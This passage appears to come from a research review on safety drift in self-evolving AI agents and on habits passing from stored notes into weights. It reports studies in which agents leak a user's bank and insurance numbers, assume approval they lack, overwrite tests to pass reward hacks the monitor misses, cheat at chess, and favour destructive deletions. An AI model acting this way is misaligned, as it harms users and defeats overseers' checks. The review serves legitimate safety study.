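They found a similar problem in SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer through tasks that get harder as it improves. It completed unsafe actions in 39.5 per cent of test cases before training and 55.3 per cent afterwards. The rate rose from 18.2 to 71.4 per cent for phishing websites, but fell from 44.4 to 12.5 per cent in cases involving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots.

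These experiments show that training a model on its own work can make it less cautious, even when that work is harmless. They don't show whether the contents of a particular note would end up in the model's weights, which would take a different kind of experiment to test.

### Notes from harmless tasks

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested notes more broadly in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. Their agents first did harmless tasks on websites or in a simulated home and used Agent Workflow Memory to store what they learned. The researchers then tested the agents on harmful tasks with and without the stored notes. The table shows attack success rates before and after the agents built up notes, where higher is worse.

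| Model | BrowserART (web) | Agent-SafetyBench (web) | SafeAgentBench (home) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0% → 50.0% | 56.9% → 63.6% | 21.2% → 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0% → 23.0% | 34.6% → 37.7% | 30.1% → 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0% → 61.0% | 39.7% → 42.5% | 24.5% → 36.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0% → 53.0% | 45.9% → 51.1% | 25.3% → 28.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.0% → 76.0% | 51.8% → 54.2% | 20.1% → 27.9% |
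| Qwen3-14B | 62.0% → 73.0% | 56.2% → 58.1% | 20.4% → 29.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0% → 77.0% | 56.6% → 58.4% | 15.6% → 21.2% |

Some of these changes are small. BrowserART has only 100 harmful tasks, so the increase for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is six tasks. But the rate went up in all 21 comparisons, which would be very unlikely if the notes had no effect.

The researchers also checked whether any extra text would have the same effect. With notes from ReasoningBank, which keeps adding them as the agent works, GPT-4o's attack success rate on BrowserART rose from 37 to 51 per cent. When they replaced the notes with the ordinary instructions, expanded to the same length, the rate was 38 per cent. This control makes the study stronger evidence than the malware experiment, which had no such control.

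When the researchers tracked agents using ReasoningBank over time, unsafe behaviour rose early and then mostly levelled off, and none of the seven models returned to its starting level. In a longer run of more than 800 steps, Qwen3-32B's failure rate on Agent-SafetyBench kept rising, from about 52 per cent to just over 55 per cent. That is only around 20 more failures out of 657 cases, in one model, so there is much better evidence that the damage persists than that it keeps growing.

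### Why harmless successes weaken caution

One of the harmful household tasks was to pour water from a mug onto an alarm clock and turn the clock on. ReasoningBank retrieved three notes for it, with advice to focus on the objects the task requires, find an object before using it, and not worry about a few unnecessary steps. The advice is reasonable for carrying out a task, but it doesn't help the agent decide whether the task is a good idea.

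An agent that gets only harmless tasks never has a good reason to refuse one, so its notes contain no examples of justified refusal, and each new note adds another example of doing the task. Zhao and colleagues found that unsafe behaviour increased when they put more of these notes in the context, even though each note was harmless.

The way systems choose which notes to keep can make this worse. If a system judges notes by whether the agent finished its tasks, a warning that made the agent stop counts as a failure and may be discarded, leaving later agents with no record of it. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that such systems will gradually lose their safety-related notes this way.

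However, some of the apparent loss of caution comes from the agent becoming more competent. Zhao and colleagues had people examine cases where the notes had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. On the household tasks, the main cause in 18 to 39 per cent of these cases, depending on the model, was that the notes helped the agent write its plan in the correct format. Without the notes, the agent had done no harm because it had failed to produce a usable plan. These cases do add risk, but they don't show that the notes made the agent less willing to refuse.

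One remedy is to store refusals too. Adding notes from refusing 50 harmful tasks made attack success rise much less, but GPT-4o then completed fewer harmless tasks. Lessons about refusing, like those about acting, can easily lose the conditions under which they apply.

User feedback can also make notes worse. In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a mixture of accurate and misleading notes and asked for advice over three rounds. In one version, a simulated user praised risky shortcuts and criticised careful answers. By the third round, GPT-5 gave unsafe advice in 78 per cent of cases with this feedback, compared with 59 per cent without it. The researchers had planted the misleading notes, so the experiment shows how feedback worsens an existing problem but not how one begins.

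### Ordinary requests from a demanding user

*SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) studied drift in a personal assistant with access to a fictional user's emails, calendar, finances and health records. The assistant could change its standing instructions, memory or skills, but not its weights. It first did a series of everyday tasks for a user who wanted thorough and efficient work, then new tasks where the same habits might be unsafe. After each everyday task, the assistant learned whether it had completed the job, but not whether it had acted safely.

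An assistant running on Grok 4.3 made it a permanent rule to include full insurance numbers in all benefits paperwork. Later, the user wanted to tell a friend she might be late for dinner, and asked for a full account with the insurance and banking details. The assistant put her insurance and bank account numbers in the message. A copy of the assistant that had never updated itself handled the same request safely. Another assistant wrote a tool that hid sensitive data only when specifically told to, and a third replaced "approval needed" with an assumption that it already had authority.

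The assistants that updated themselves failed 316 of 720 safety tests (44 per cent), and the unchanged copies failed none. The unchanged copies had no failures because Das and colleagues kept only tests that those copies passed. Software also rewrote the requests to find ones that the updated assistants would fail, so 44 per cent is not an estimate of how often such an assistant would fail in ordinary use.

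A fairer comparison includes every request the software tried during its search. The updated assistants failed on 1,105 of these 3,435 requests, or 32 per cent, and the unchanged copies failed on 833, or 24 per cent. These requests still come from a search for failures, but the results suggest that the updates add to a risk that was already considerable. The updated assistants also completed more tasks, 47.2 per cent against 35.7 per cent, so a developer who looked only at completion would see an improvement.

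Changes to skills caused failures most often, in 55.8 per cent of the selected tests, compared with 38.8 per cent for changes to standing instructions and 37.1 per cent for changes to memory. A faulty skill can do harm without any sign in the assistant's reasoning, because the mistake is in the program the assistant runs.

### Do newer models have the same problem?

The malware and household studies used models that are now well behind the best available. SEABench included a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which failed 30 per cent of the selected tests, compared with 61 per cent for Kimi K2.5. Newer models may do better, but the problem remains.

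*The Memory Trap* (2026) provides more direct evidence. In one experiment, a user told GPT-5.6 to prioritise speed on one task, and the model saved a note about it. The note increased unsafe actions in later tasks in all four comparisons, for example from 18 to 30 per cent in one and from 7 to 29 per cent in another. When the model received a transcript of the original conversation instead, its behaviour stayed close to normal. Raw logs were also often more useful than notes in the accuracy experiments.

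The models also differed in how broadly they recorded permissions. When a user gave permission for something, GPT-5.6 recorded it as a standing rule in only 15 per cent of its notes, compared with 69 to 94 per cent for the Claude models.

### Many agents with one set of notes

None of the four main studies tested a large group of agents that read and write the same notes. Zhao and colleagues list settings with several agents among the gaps in their work, and Das and colleagues gave each assistant its own files. This omission is important because companies that run thousands of copies of an agent have good reasons to share notes between them.

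If agents shared their notes, one agent's rare accident could affect all of them. Suppose one task in 10,000 ends with a misleading success like the refund. An agent that does 100 tasks would have about a 1 per cent chance of encountering one. A thousand copies that do 100 tasks each would encounter about ten in total, and every copy could then read the notes on them. But the shared notes would also contain many more ordinary cases, which might correct a bad lesson or crowd it out. The existing experiments don't show which effect would be stronger.

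Drift in shared notes could also be harder to notice. If the agents that read the notes also decide which new ones to keep, a change in their judgement will affect which ones they choose. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that a test can record every update and still miss drift when the standard for accepting updates has changed too. For example, agents that have come to see skipped tests as normal will probably approve a new note that recommends skipping more of them.

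## How much of what the notes say ends up in the weights?

When a developer trains a model on logs from agents that worked with shared notes, the model could learn the facts in a note, the habit the note produced, or just a way of talking about it. Gou and colleagues found that distillation kept 64.8 per cent of the benefit of past experience on software tasks, but that figure is based on solved tasks and doesn't show which of these the model had learned. More detailed experiments suggest that much of the notes' content never reaches the weights, and that some of what does is hard to notice.

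### A robot arm with and without its memory

*Externalise the Memory* (Tu, 2026) compared storing the same memory in the weights and in the context. A simulated robot arm had to get within 5 cm of a target cube. In each round, the model Gemma-4-31B looked at a camera image and chose a point, and ordinary software moved the arm there. After each attempt, the model wrote a short lesson. At the start of a new attempt, it received the lessons from the most similar past attempts, each with that attempt's opening camera image. The model reached the cube in 49.3 per cent of attempts with this memory and 22 per cent without it.

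Tu then trained four students on logs of the model working with its memory. All four started from the same Gemma model and trained on the same 2,791 rounds, 992 as good examples and 1,799 as bad ones. They differed only in what they learned to write before each action: nothing, the teacher's reasoning, the gist of the retrieved lessons, or both. Training changed only an adapter, a small set of weights added to the model. Tu registered the hypotheses and main statistical tests before training any student, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards.

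The table gives the number of successes in 100 attempts. The untrained model's score without the memory comes from a separate run with different starting positions.

| Model | Without the memory | With the memory in context |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 22 | 48 |
| Trained on actions only | 25 | 53 |
| Trained on reasoning and actions | 15 | 49 |
| Trained on lessons and actions | 19 | 55 |
| Trained on lessons, reasoning and actions | 26 | 53 |

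In the main registered test, the student trained on lessons, reasoning and actions beat the one trained on actions alone by 1 percentage point, which is not statistically significant. Attaching the memory to the student trained on reasoning and actions, without changing its weights, added 34 points. Tu had not registered that comparison, and it probably overstates the memory's benefit a little because it starts from the weakest student. In the registered comparison, the same memory-assisted student scored 23 points higher than the student trained on all three. When Tu later attached the memory to the other three students, their scores rose by 27 to 36 points. The untrained model did about as well with the memory as any of the students, so training added nothing detectable on top of the memory.

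The one-point result shows only whether adding the text of the lessons helps. The student trained only on actions was also copying a teacher that had its memory, so its data already contained the memory's effect on behaviour. All four students scored between 15 and 26, close to the untrained model's 22, which is better evidence that the memory's benefit as a whole did not transfer.

### An average correction and a situational one

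Training did change the students' behaviour, though. Tu measured how far to one side of the arm's starting position each model aimed in the first round. The teacher aimed 10.6 cm to the side on average without its memory, and 7.1 cm in its later attempts with it. The four students aimed between 7.1 and 8.2 cm, so they had picked up the teacher's average correction. This included the student that had not trained on any of the lessons' text.

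With the memory in its context, a student aimed only 3.2 cm to the side on average, and its aim varied more from one attempt to the next. Its first move also tended to be larger when the attempt called for a larger correction, which was not true of students without the memory. Tu concludes that training passed on the correction that was right on average, but not how to adjust it to the situation.

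A little mathematics shows why this can happen. Suppose that attempt $s$ needs a correction of $\delta(s)$, and that the student hasn't learned to tell from the situation which correction applies. The single value $c$ with the smallest average squared error is then the mean:

$$\arg\min_c\ \mathbb{E}\big[(c - \delta(s))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}[\delta(s)]$$

If half the attempts need a correction of 2 cm and the other half need 14 cm, the student learns to correct by 8 cm. That is the right average, but its first move is 6 cm off on every attempt. Training can therefore measurably change a model's behaviour without improving its success rate, and a developer who looked only at the success rate would conclude that training had done nothing.

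Tu goes further and argues that weights can only approximate a correction that depends on the situation with a constant one. That is too strong as a general claim, because a model's weights routinely produce different actions for different inputs. For instance, the Detective player that Gou and colleagues trained learned to avoid one restaurant at one point in the game. Tu's finding is better read as describing what the model failed to learn in this training run.

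### How far the robot result reaches

The main test was too small to reliably detect a 10-point difference, the smallest that Tu had decided would count. With 100 attempts per student, it had only about a one-in-four chance of doing so. The confidence interval for the difference runs from −11 to +13 points. Tu therefore withdraws the hypothesis that the memory moved into the weights, but does not claim to have refuted it.

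The students may also have had too few examples or too little capacity. They trained once, on fewer than a thousand good rounds, with small adapters, and learning a rule for matching corrections to situations takes more examples than learning an average correction. In addition, each lesson came with a camera image when the memory was in context, but the training targets contained only text. The images may account for much of the advantage of having the memory in context, and Tu did not test them separately.

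A software fault also reset the simulation after 24 seconds, so long attempts continued from a new position. The fault made little difference to the results. When Tu counted only successes before the reset, training on the lessons lowered success by 2 points and attaching the memory raised it by 36.

The result was weaker on a harder task, in which the arm had to reach a position in a two-armed set-up. Success rose from 14 to 20 in 100 attempts with the memory, a difference that could easily be chance. The memory held only 100 past attempts, compared with 547 for the first task. Even the average correction mostly failed to transfer to the student's weights. The student's first move was on average 28 per cent as large as the teacher's, but it matched the teacher's when the student had the memory in its context.

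### Which kinds of experience do better in the weights?

Wu, Ding and Huang (2026), in *Not All Experience Belongs in the Weights*, made a similar comparison for agents that operate phone apps by looking at the screen, and their answer depends on the kind of experience. They used three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and two test environments, a simulated phone called MobileGym and a set of real Android apps called AndroidWorld. Software divided each agent's logs into four kinds of item:

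- A locator records where a button or field is on a screen.
- A procedure is a short series of steps that recurs within one type of task.
- A state fact is a condition that must hold before an action will work.
- A lesson pairs an action that failed with the one that later succeeded in the same state.

The researchers gave the agents each kind of item either as notes in context or through fine-tuning, and tested them on new tasks. They also measured two properties of the items before any training. Recurrence is the share of unrelated tasks in the same app in which an item comes up again. State-dependence measures how much an item's usefulness depends on the app being in a particular state:

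$$\kappa_0 = 1 - \frac{a_R}{a_E}$$

Here $a_E$ is how often an item gives the same answer in two nearly identical states, and $a_R$ is how often it does so in two states that are only roughly similar. A search button that never moves has a $\kappa_0$ of zero. The last column is the gain in MobileGym success with the items in the weights minus the gain with them in context, in percentage points.

| Kind of item | Recurrence | State-dependence | Advantage of the weights |
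|---|---|---|---|
| Locators | 0.39 | 0.10 | +4.9 |
| Lessons | 0.45 | 0.53 | +1.5 |
| State facts | 0.32 | 0.56 | −4.1 |
| Procedures | 0.05 | 0.66 | −4.2 |

Fine-tuning on locators raised success by 6.7 points, compared with 1.8 when the agent read them as notes. For procedures, fine-tuning raised success by 1.0 point and reading notes raised it by 5.2. Comparing the two methods on whole logs combines these effects, which may be why earlier comparisons disagreed.

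Wu and colleagues used the two properties to derive a rule for whether an item belongs in the weights or in context. It was right in all 24 combinations of item, model and environment, each time for a model family they hadn't used to fit it. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the same four kinds of item appear six times each. They also ran a stricter check by splitting the lessons and the state facts according to how often they recurred, and the rule placed all twelve halves correctly. Lessons that recurred often did 2.5 points better in the weights, and rarer ones did 1.8 points better in context.

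Repetition in the training data had a similar effect. Copying all the procedures eight times before fine-tuning shrank their disadvantage in the weights from 4.2 points to 0.8. Shared notes can create this kind of repetition, because a note that every agent reads on every task can affect thousands of logs. On this evidence, the pnpm habit is a good candidate for the weights, since it comes up constantly and the right command is the same each time.

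Wu and colleagues' result for lessons seems to contradict Tu's, where retrieved lessons helped only in context. Tu suggests that the phone agents' lessons hold in any situation and so act like an average correction. Wu and colleagues' measurements don't fit this explanation well, because their lessons depend on the state almost as much as their state facts do. Recurrence explains the result better. The disagreement may also be smaller than it looks, since the advantage of training lessons into the weights was indistinguishable from zero in half of the comparisons.

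### Practice, not information

Some of the apparent learning from the items was only practice. Fine-tuning one model on its own procedures raised its success by 0.9 points. Fine-tuning it only on its own successful work, without any procedures that were new to it, raised success by 0.6 points, so the information in the procedures added very little. Training the model on procedures from another model family lowered its success by 7.5 points, while giving it those procedures as notes raised success by 3.6 points. This supports Letta's case that text is easier to move between models, at least for procedures.

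Training also made the agents less likely to change their actions after reading a note. Before training, reading a note changed the agent's next action in 42 per cent of the steps tested. After training on the same items, this fell to 16 per cent for locators, 15 per cent for lessons and 22 per cent for procedures. Wu and colleagues think this is because the trained agents already did what the notes recommended.

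A developer who corrects a note after training on it can't count on the correction to take full effect. The researchers trained agents on one version of some apps and then gave them notes for a newer version. When the two versions called for different actions, the agents followed the new note in 52 per cent of cases for items that rarely recur and 43 per cent for items that often do. With the often-recurring items, they took neither action in 36 per cent of cases. Agents with outdated weights and correct notes also did 2.7 to 12.7 points worse than agents with the correct notes alone.

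### Exact details

Weights also seem to be a poor place for exact details. In *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs*, Suri and Manocha (2026) built a system that uses a second neural network, instead of ordinary training, to turn a history of conversations into an adapter. They tested it with several small models on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations. Two of the models answered about 22 per cent of the questions correctly with the adapter alone, and about 41 per cent with retrieved passages from the conversations instead. With both, they answered 48 and 52 per cent correctly, so the adapter added something that the passages lacked.

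The difference was largest for questions about time. The models answered 5 to 6 per cent of these correctly with the adapter alone, and 20 to 23 per cent with the retrieved text instead. On open-domain questions, they did slightly better with the adapter than with the text, although their general knowledge may have helped there. Suri and Manocha designed the system with the adapter's weakness on details in mind, and kept the original text to supply exact dates, names and figures. The tests used conversations rather than agents' logs, but notes are full of similar details.

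### References to notes that are gone

A model can learn to mention a note without learning much from it. Tu reports that the student trained on lessons and reasoning still wrote out past lessons when it had no memory in its context, but doing so did not improve its results. Tu did not save enough of the text to count how often this happened.

Liu and colleagues found references to removed skills in up to 46 per cent of their trained models' test runs, and in 18 to 75 per cent of the successful runs in the training data. After 60 rounds of reinforcement learning without the skill, the models solved more tasks, but the references were still 69 to 86 per cent as common as before. The reward depended only on success, so the models were not penalised for false references.

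A model's references to skills are a poor measure of how much it has absorbed. In a household task that required finding a desk lamp, the model trained on unedited runs wrote that "according to the skills" it should look on a desk or side table, though it had no skills in its context. Models trained on corrected runs went to the same desk without mentioning any skills.

These models learned more from skill-guided runs than from practice alone. When the researchers trained one model on 773 successful runs it had completed without a skill, it solved 54.7 per cent of the household tasks in AlfWorld. When they instead trained it on the same number of skill-guided runs, with the skill removed from the data, it solved 82.5 per cent. Wu and colleagues found very different results for procedures. One likely reason is that AlfWorld has only six kinds of chore, so the same guidance applies repeatedly,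 whereas the phone agents' procedures rarely came up in unrelated tasks.

### A skill that seems lost

A test can also underestimate what the weights contain. Qiu and colleagues recovered skills that models seemed to have forgotten by giving the models the skills' exact names. They also tracked the decline step by step in models trained by three different methods. When scores without the name first reached zero, the models still scored 77 to 84 per cent with it, not far below their scores right after learning the skills.

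Scores with the name fell later. Within 20 training steps on the new family, they had dropped to about 58 per cent for fine-tuning and GRPO, and to zero for SKILL0. The models therefore lost access to the skill before they lost the skill itself, and an ordinary test can't distinguish these two stages.

The name also supplies part of the answer, however, because each answer must include the names of the right tools. An untrained model given the names chose the right tools in 92.65 per cent of cases, though it completed no task. When it was also given the correct input fields for each tool, it completed 70.1 per cent of the tasks, while the trained model completed 69.85 per cent with the names alone. The trained model may therefore have kept little in its weights, and most of that could be knowledge of which inputs each tool takes.

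The wording that triggers an unwanted habit could be in the bad note itself. If so, deleting the note would only hide the habit until a later note used similar wording, though none of these studies tested this.

### Would a general lean transfer more easily than the note behind it?

Suppose the shared notes allow agents to skip the slow tests for small changes, and 70 per cent of changes are small. Agents that follow the notes skip the tests in 70 per cent of tasks. A model trained on their logs might learn to skip the tests only for small changes. If it learned only the average, as Tu's students did, it would skip them 70 per cent of the time regardless of size, including for most large changes. Training would then have put the tendency to check less into the weights, but not the condition that made it reasonable.

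This is an inference from experiments on robots and phones, and it needs a direct test. A coding model can see how large a change is, so it might learn the condition from enough examples. The weights can also take up specific details, since the position of a button transferred better than anything else Wu and colleagues tried. Transfer seems to depend on how often a behaviour comes up and how little it varies with the situation. A tendency to check less could easily be both frequent and consistent, because almost every coding task offers a chance to act on it.

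The work on unsafe skills doesn't directly test how much of the notes ends up in the weights. Mao and colleagues didn't train the model, and neither did Shao and colleagues in their memory tests, so the harm came from the stored text. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026), harmless skills led agents running on five different models to take unsafe actions on harmful requests, but those skills were also in the context.

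The closest experiment is in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, which Azarbal, one of the researchers, describes as a form of context distillation. GPT-4o-mini wrote code under a prompt that encouraged it to cheat by writing special cases to pass a test. The researchers kept only the honest solutions, removed the prompt, and trained the model on the remaining 146 examples. The trained model cheated more often than before, so the prompt had biased the data toward cheating even though both the prompt and the cheating solutions had been removed.

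Some of that lean was visible in the training examples. Half of the reasoning mentioned a test case, and about a third stated an intention to pass the tests, so the model may just have learned to think about tests more. Training on the answers without the reasoning would help settle this, as a reader suggested and Azarbal agreed. The effect also depended on how often the model cheated beforehand. The same data made GPT-4o cheat more, but GPT-4.1, which already cheated often, cheated less. The prompt was also an instruction from the researchers, not a note that agents had written and gradually changed.

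A lean can also pass to a different model. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained two copies of Qwen3-32B to make opposite choices when a business goal conflicted with a risk of harm to people. Both copies then answered the same science and technology questions, and each smaller student model was trained on the correct answers from one of these teachers. In later tests, a student based on Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm in 58.7 per cent of cases if it had learned from the cautious teacher, and in 31.0 per cent if it had learned from the other. The effect was weaker and less consistent with teachers from the Mistral family, and it didn't reliably change how often students refused harmful requests. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) also found that unsafe habits can pass to a student through filtered agent logs. Tang and Yen, though, had trained the lean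 into the teacher's weights, whereas an agent that follows a drifted note has the lean only in its context.

A direct test would need some agents to work with a drifted note and others without it. Researchers would train one model on each set of logs, with the note removed, and compare how often each model runs tests on small changes, on large changes, and in projects the note never mentioned. If the model trained on the first set ran fewer tests everywhere, it would have learned to test less without learning that this applies only to small changes. If it ran fewer tests only on small changes, it would have learned the rule itself.

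## Can unwanted habits pass through training data that has been cleaned?

Developers rarely train on every log they collect. If their agents have picked up a bad habit, they usually remove the trajectories that show it and train on the rest. In reinforcement learning, developers can withhold the reward instead. For example, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes regular audits of trajectories and a grader that sets the reward for confirmed reward hacks to zero. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2 per cent of trajectories throughout training.

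That figure leaves out hacks the grader missed. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), researchers filtered out the hacks a monitor could detect, and the models kept cheating, almost entirely in ways the monitor could not detect. Even a filter that catches every bad trajectory may not be enough, because the remaining trajectories can pass on a habit that none of them shows.

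### A success filter that missed 1.2 per cent

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, measured what a few missed examples can do. Their task is an arithmetic puzzle in which a model must combine some numbers to reach a target and write the answer into a program. The program comes with a file of tests, which the model can also edit. A run that passes the tests earns the reward $R_{\text{proxy}} = 1$. A separate check of the arithmetic, which plays no part in training, gives $R_{\text{true}}$. A run is a hack if

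$$R_{\text{proxy}} = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad R_{\text{true}} = 0$$

so a filter that keeps every passing run keeps every successful hack too.

The researchers collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed. About 1.2 per cent of these were hacks, because o4-mini had occasionally cheated, without being told to, when it couldn't find an answer. The researchers then fine-tuned other models on the 15,599 solutions and trained them further with reinforcement learning.

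Right after fine-tuning, the models hardly ever cheated, so evaluating them at that point would have revealed almost nothing wrong. During reinforcement learning, some of them began to cheat within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B ended up cheating in 96 per cent of runs, although it had not learned to cheat when trained by reinforcement learning alone. It cheated by overwriting the tests, which was one of o4-mini's tricks. Llama-3.1-8B, however, almost never cheated, and two smaller models stayed below 20 per cent.

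When the researchers removed every hack from the training data before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B's cheating stayed near zero through the same reinforcement learning. The model also solved more puzzles honestly than with any other remedy they tried. Filtering worked very well here, but it relied on an exact check of the arithmetic, and developers have no such check for whether an agent was right to skip a slow test.

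### Traits in unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up a trait from training data unrelated to that trait, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They gave one copy of a model, the teacher, an instruction in its context to love a particular animal, such as the cat, and had it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. Software discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators. They then trained a second copy, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers without the instruction. In many of these experiments, the student became more likely to name the teacher's animal as its favourite.

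This is context distillation on tasks where the teacher's extra text is irrelevant. An agent that fixes a spelling mistake with a note about slow tests in its context is much like a teacher that lists numbers with an instruction to love cats in its context.

Subliminal learning depends mainly on whether the two models share a base model. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the original work, a preference for owls passed between models with the same base but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Successive versions of an agent often share a base, so in the loop from notes to weights, the model that writes the logs and the model that trains on them may both come from the same $\theta_{\text{base}}$. For instance, Grok 4.6 shares a base with Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.7 does not. If subliminal learning matters in practice, logs written by the previous version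 of a developer's own model are riskier than logs written by another company's model.

### How can numbers carry a preference?

Zur and colleagues proposed an explanation called token entanglement. Training that makes a certain number more probable also makes the name of some animal more probable, because the model happens to link the two internally. Schrodi and colleagues then showed that the effect persists when the training numbers have no such links. They traced it to a small share of positions in the answers, called divergence tokens, where teachers with different traits would write different numbers.

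Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, object that these accounts locate the signal but don't explain how the student acquires the trait. Their own explanation uses steering vectors. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, and a steering vector is a fixed list that someone adds to them to shift the model's behaviour. Blank and colleagues measured the average shift that the instruction causes in the teacher:

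$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h(s_{\text{trait}}, x) - h(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\big]$$

Here $h$ stands for the activations, $x$ is a request for numbers, $s_{\text{trait}}$ is the instruction to love cats and $s_{\text{neutral}}$ is a neutral instruction. The student's shift is the change that training causes in its activations, measured with the neutral instruction both before and after training. As training went on, this shift came to point in nearly the same direction as the teacher's.

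On this account, the instruction acts like a vector that slightly changes everything the teacher writes, including its numbers. The student learns a similar vector because that helps it predict the numbers, and this vector also makes it prefer cats. Two interventions support this explanation. When the researchers removed the teacher's vector, $v_{\text{teacher}}$, from its activations while it wrote the numbers, the student picked up almost none of the preference. When they reversed the student's shift after training, more than half of its new preference disappeared.

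The account also explains why a shared base model matters, since different models represent the same concept with different directions in their activations. Adding a vector from OLMo made OLMo worse at predicting numbers from another model, Qwen. But when two versions of OLMo were compared, one trained to follow instructions and the other to reason at length, each version's vector helped predict the other's numbers. This suggests the signal can survive a fair amount of further training, although this test measured only prediction, not whether a preference passed between the two versions.

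Hadley and Gultepe (2026) found more evidence in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that the signal depends on the details of the weights, not on meaning. Adding random noise to the weights of both teacher and student multiplied the transfer by 1.9 in a Gemma model and 1.3 in a Llama model.

### Rules and cheating

A steering vector pushes a model in the same direction whatever the task, so it should carry a general tendency better than a rule that applies only in certain conditions. The robot arm similarly learned an average correction but not when to apply it. In tests by Blank and colleagues, traits that a steering vector could not produce did not pass to the student model.

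Conditional rules can pass through cleaned data, however. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned teacher models to answer in French if the user's message contained a woman's name and in English otherwise. They then trained student models on about 90,000 number lists the teachers had generated, none of which contained a name or a word of French. The students answered in French on 23.5 per cent of messages with a woman's name, compared with 95.5 per cent for the teachers. The students never answered in French on the other messages.

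They also steered a teacher to cheat in a chess environment where a model can win only by hacking the game, for instance by overwriting the positions of the pieces. Students trained on 100,000 of this teacher's number lists tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the untrained model. Students of teachers without this bias tried to cheat in at most 7.3 per cent of games, so training on numbers alone didn't cause the increase.

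In both experiments, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for up to 32 possible next tokens at each position, which contain much more information than the finished text. The rule about French also passed through the text alone, but that took 4.5 million number lists, and the share of French answers peaked at 17.0 per cent. Systems that use full context distillation do pass on probabilities, so the difficulty of transferring habits through text alone offers limited protection.

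### How fragile is the effect?

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA, a common type of adapter. LoRA leaves each matrix of original weights $W_0$ unchanged and adds a small trained term to it:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The matrices $B$ and $A$ are much smaller than $W_0$. The rank $r$ sets how complex a change they can express, and $\alpha$ scales the size of that change. Where a trait transferred, the effect was generally strongest at intermediate ranks, and it vanished when the researchers trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found subliminal learning only with low-rank training. The difference between low-rank and full training matters here because Cursor updates all of Composer's weights in live training.

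The students' preferences also depended heavily on context. In one test, the teacher model had a preference for wolves, and the student was trained on its output with Qwen's standard opening instruction in context. With the same instruction, 50.4 per cent of the student's answers about favourite animals mentioned wolves. Without it, only 12.9 per cent did, close to the untrained model's 8.9 per cent. Agents tend to run with the same standing instructions every day, though, so the contexts in training and use would often match.

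The experiments also usually need tens of thousands of examples, all from a teacher with the same trait, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026). Dubiński and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established how much the effect matters for commercial models. They note that production datasets are larger and more varied, and may overlap in meaning with the trait, which could make the transfer stronger.

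### A teacher trained to delete things

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis looked for a similar effect in agents' logs. They fine-tuned a teacher model, Llama-3.1-8B, on 150 tasks where deletion was the right answer, such as dealing with an account that posts spam. The teacher then wrote 400 short plans for safe tasks, such as reading files and preparing reports.

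The filter was strict. It threw out every plan that named a destructive tool or contained any of 25 word patterns, including "remove", "clean", "drop" and "trash". A student with the same base model trained on what remained, although its prompts still listed the destructive tools among those available. The researchers then gave the student 100 ambiguous tasks, such as an account with unusual login activity, where it could delete something or choose a milder step such as suspending the account. They measured

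$$P_{\text{del}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\bigg[\sum_{a \in A_{\text{delete}}} \pi_\theta(a \mid t)\bigg]$$

which is the chance, averaged over tasks $t$, that the first real action $a$ belongs to the destructive set $A_{\text{delete}}$. Looking something up first didn't count against the model.

Some of the change could come from fine-tuning itself, so the researchers trained two more students as controls. One learned from a teacher trained on random harmless tasks. The other, the format-matched control, learned from a teacher trained on the same 150 tasks in the same format, but with each destructive tool replaced by a reversible one. The researchers also built an environment where the agent could take up to eight turns and its actions really changed files and accounts.

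| Model | One-turn plans: destructive action first | Several turns: destructive action first | Several turns: something destroyed by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of the random-task teacher | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Format-matched control | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deleting teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

The controls show that the rise from 1.2 to 35.5 per cent overstates how much of the bias passed to the student. The fine-tuned teachers wrote short plans that went straight to one action, and a student that learns this style will sometimes choose a destructive action first even if its teacher had no bias towards deletion. When the students could investigate over several turns, both controls chose a destructive action first about as rarely as the untrained model. The student of the deleting teacher was still 20.0 percentage points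 above the format-matched control, and this difference is the best estimate of the bias it inherited.

The results varied widely across the three training runs behind the 35.5 per cent average. The students chose a destructive action first in 59.8, 8.8 and 37.8 per cent of tasks. All three rates are higher than the untrained model's, but three runs are too few to predict the size of the effect in another run. Larger Qwen models also inherited the bias, with rates of 33.1 per cent against 3.8 at 14 billion parameters and 22.8 per cent against 6.6 at 32 billion.

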